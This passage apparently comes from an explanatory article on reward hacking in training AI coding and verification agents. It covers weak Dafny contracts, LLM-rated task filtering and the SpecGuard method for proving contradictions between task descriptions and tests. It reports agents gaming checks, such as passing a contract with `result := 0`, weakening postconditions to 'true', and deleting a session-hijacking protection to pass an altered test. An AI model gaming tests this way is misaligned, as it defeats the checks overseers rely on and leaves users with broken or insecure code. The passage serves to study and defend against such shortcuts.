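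A frozen specification can still be too weak. The program `result := 0` would pass the audit for *Cowbell Packing* and earn a top score. Tan's system also rejected altered contracts, but the constant programs still got through.

### Removing bad tasks

Tan responded by removing unsuitable tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each task in the full benchmark for how well the specification matched the description, how much of the answer it revealed, and how difficult the task was. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 remained. The first experiment had used tasks from APPS, the source with the smallest share of tasks kept (196 of 677).

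On the filtered tasks, the same kind of training was much less successful. The mean validation reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Removing the easy rewards would be expected to have this effect, but Tan had also added other sources and changed the answer format, so the filter may not explain the whole drop. Later, a larger model with access to Dafny's error messages and up to four attempts improved from 9.7% to 31.1% verified.

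The filter depends on a language model's judgement. DafnyCert's search for a second program could add firmer evidence. It would have exposed the weak specification in *Cowbell Packing* before training began, but not the one in the farm task, because that contract allows only one answer.

### Proving that a task is contradictory

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for a different kind of bad task, in which the description and tests contradict each other. An agent can pass such a task only by ignoring the description or tampering with the tests. In one example, a test had been altered so that it conflicted with the task. The agent made the test pass by deleting a protection against session hijacking, even though the task required it to keep that protection.

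Before the agent starts, SpecGuard has one model write a Lean specification from the task description and the code, without seeing the tests. Another model translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no program can satisfy both the specification and the tests. The proof covers only the Lean translations, so a mistake in either one can cause a false alarm.

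On 349 programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol detected 57.0% of the conflicts and proved 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% of the tasks and reached no conclusion about the rest. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts, at 72.8%. A majority vote of five GPT-5.6 Sol judgements wrongly cleared 39.8% of the tasks, but it raised false alarms on 2.3% of the original tasks, compared with 6.0% for SpecGuard.

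Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the formal translations behind the proofs and judged 52 faithful. They also collected 22 real conflicts from GitHub. SpecGuard detected nine of these and proved eight.

SpecGuard doesn't look for loose specifications. The description and contract of *Cowbell Packing* are compatible, since a correct program satisfies both, but the contract also accepts a wrong one. The defences therefore cover different shortcuts:

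| Shortcut | Frozen specification and audit | Task filter | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the postcondition to "true" | rejects it | no protection | no protection |
| Assume what needs proof | rejects it | no protection | no protection |
| Return 0 when the contract asks only for `result >= 0` | accepts it | removes the task if the rating is right | no protection |
| Call a function that contains the answer | accepts it | removes the task if the rating is right | no protection |
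| Break the described behaviour to pass a contradictory test | no protection | may remove the task | can detect the conflict in advance |
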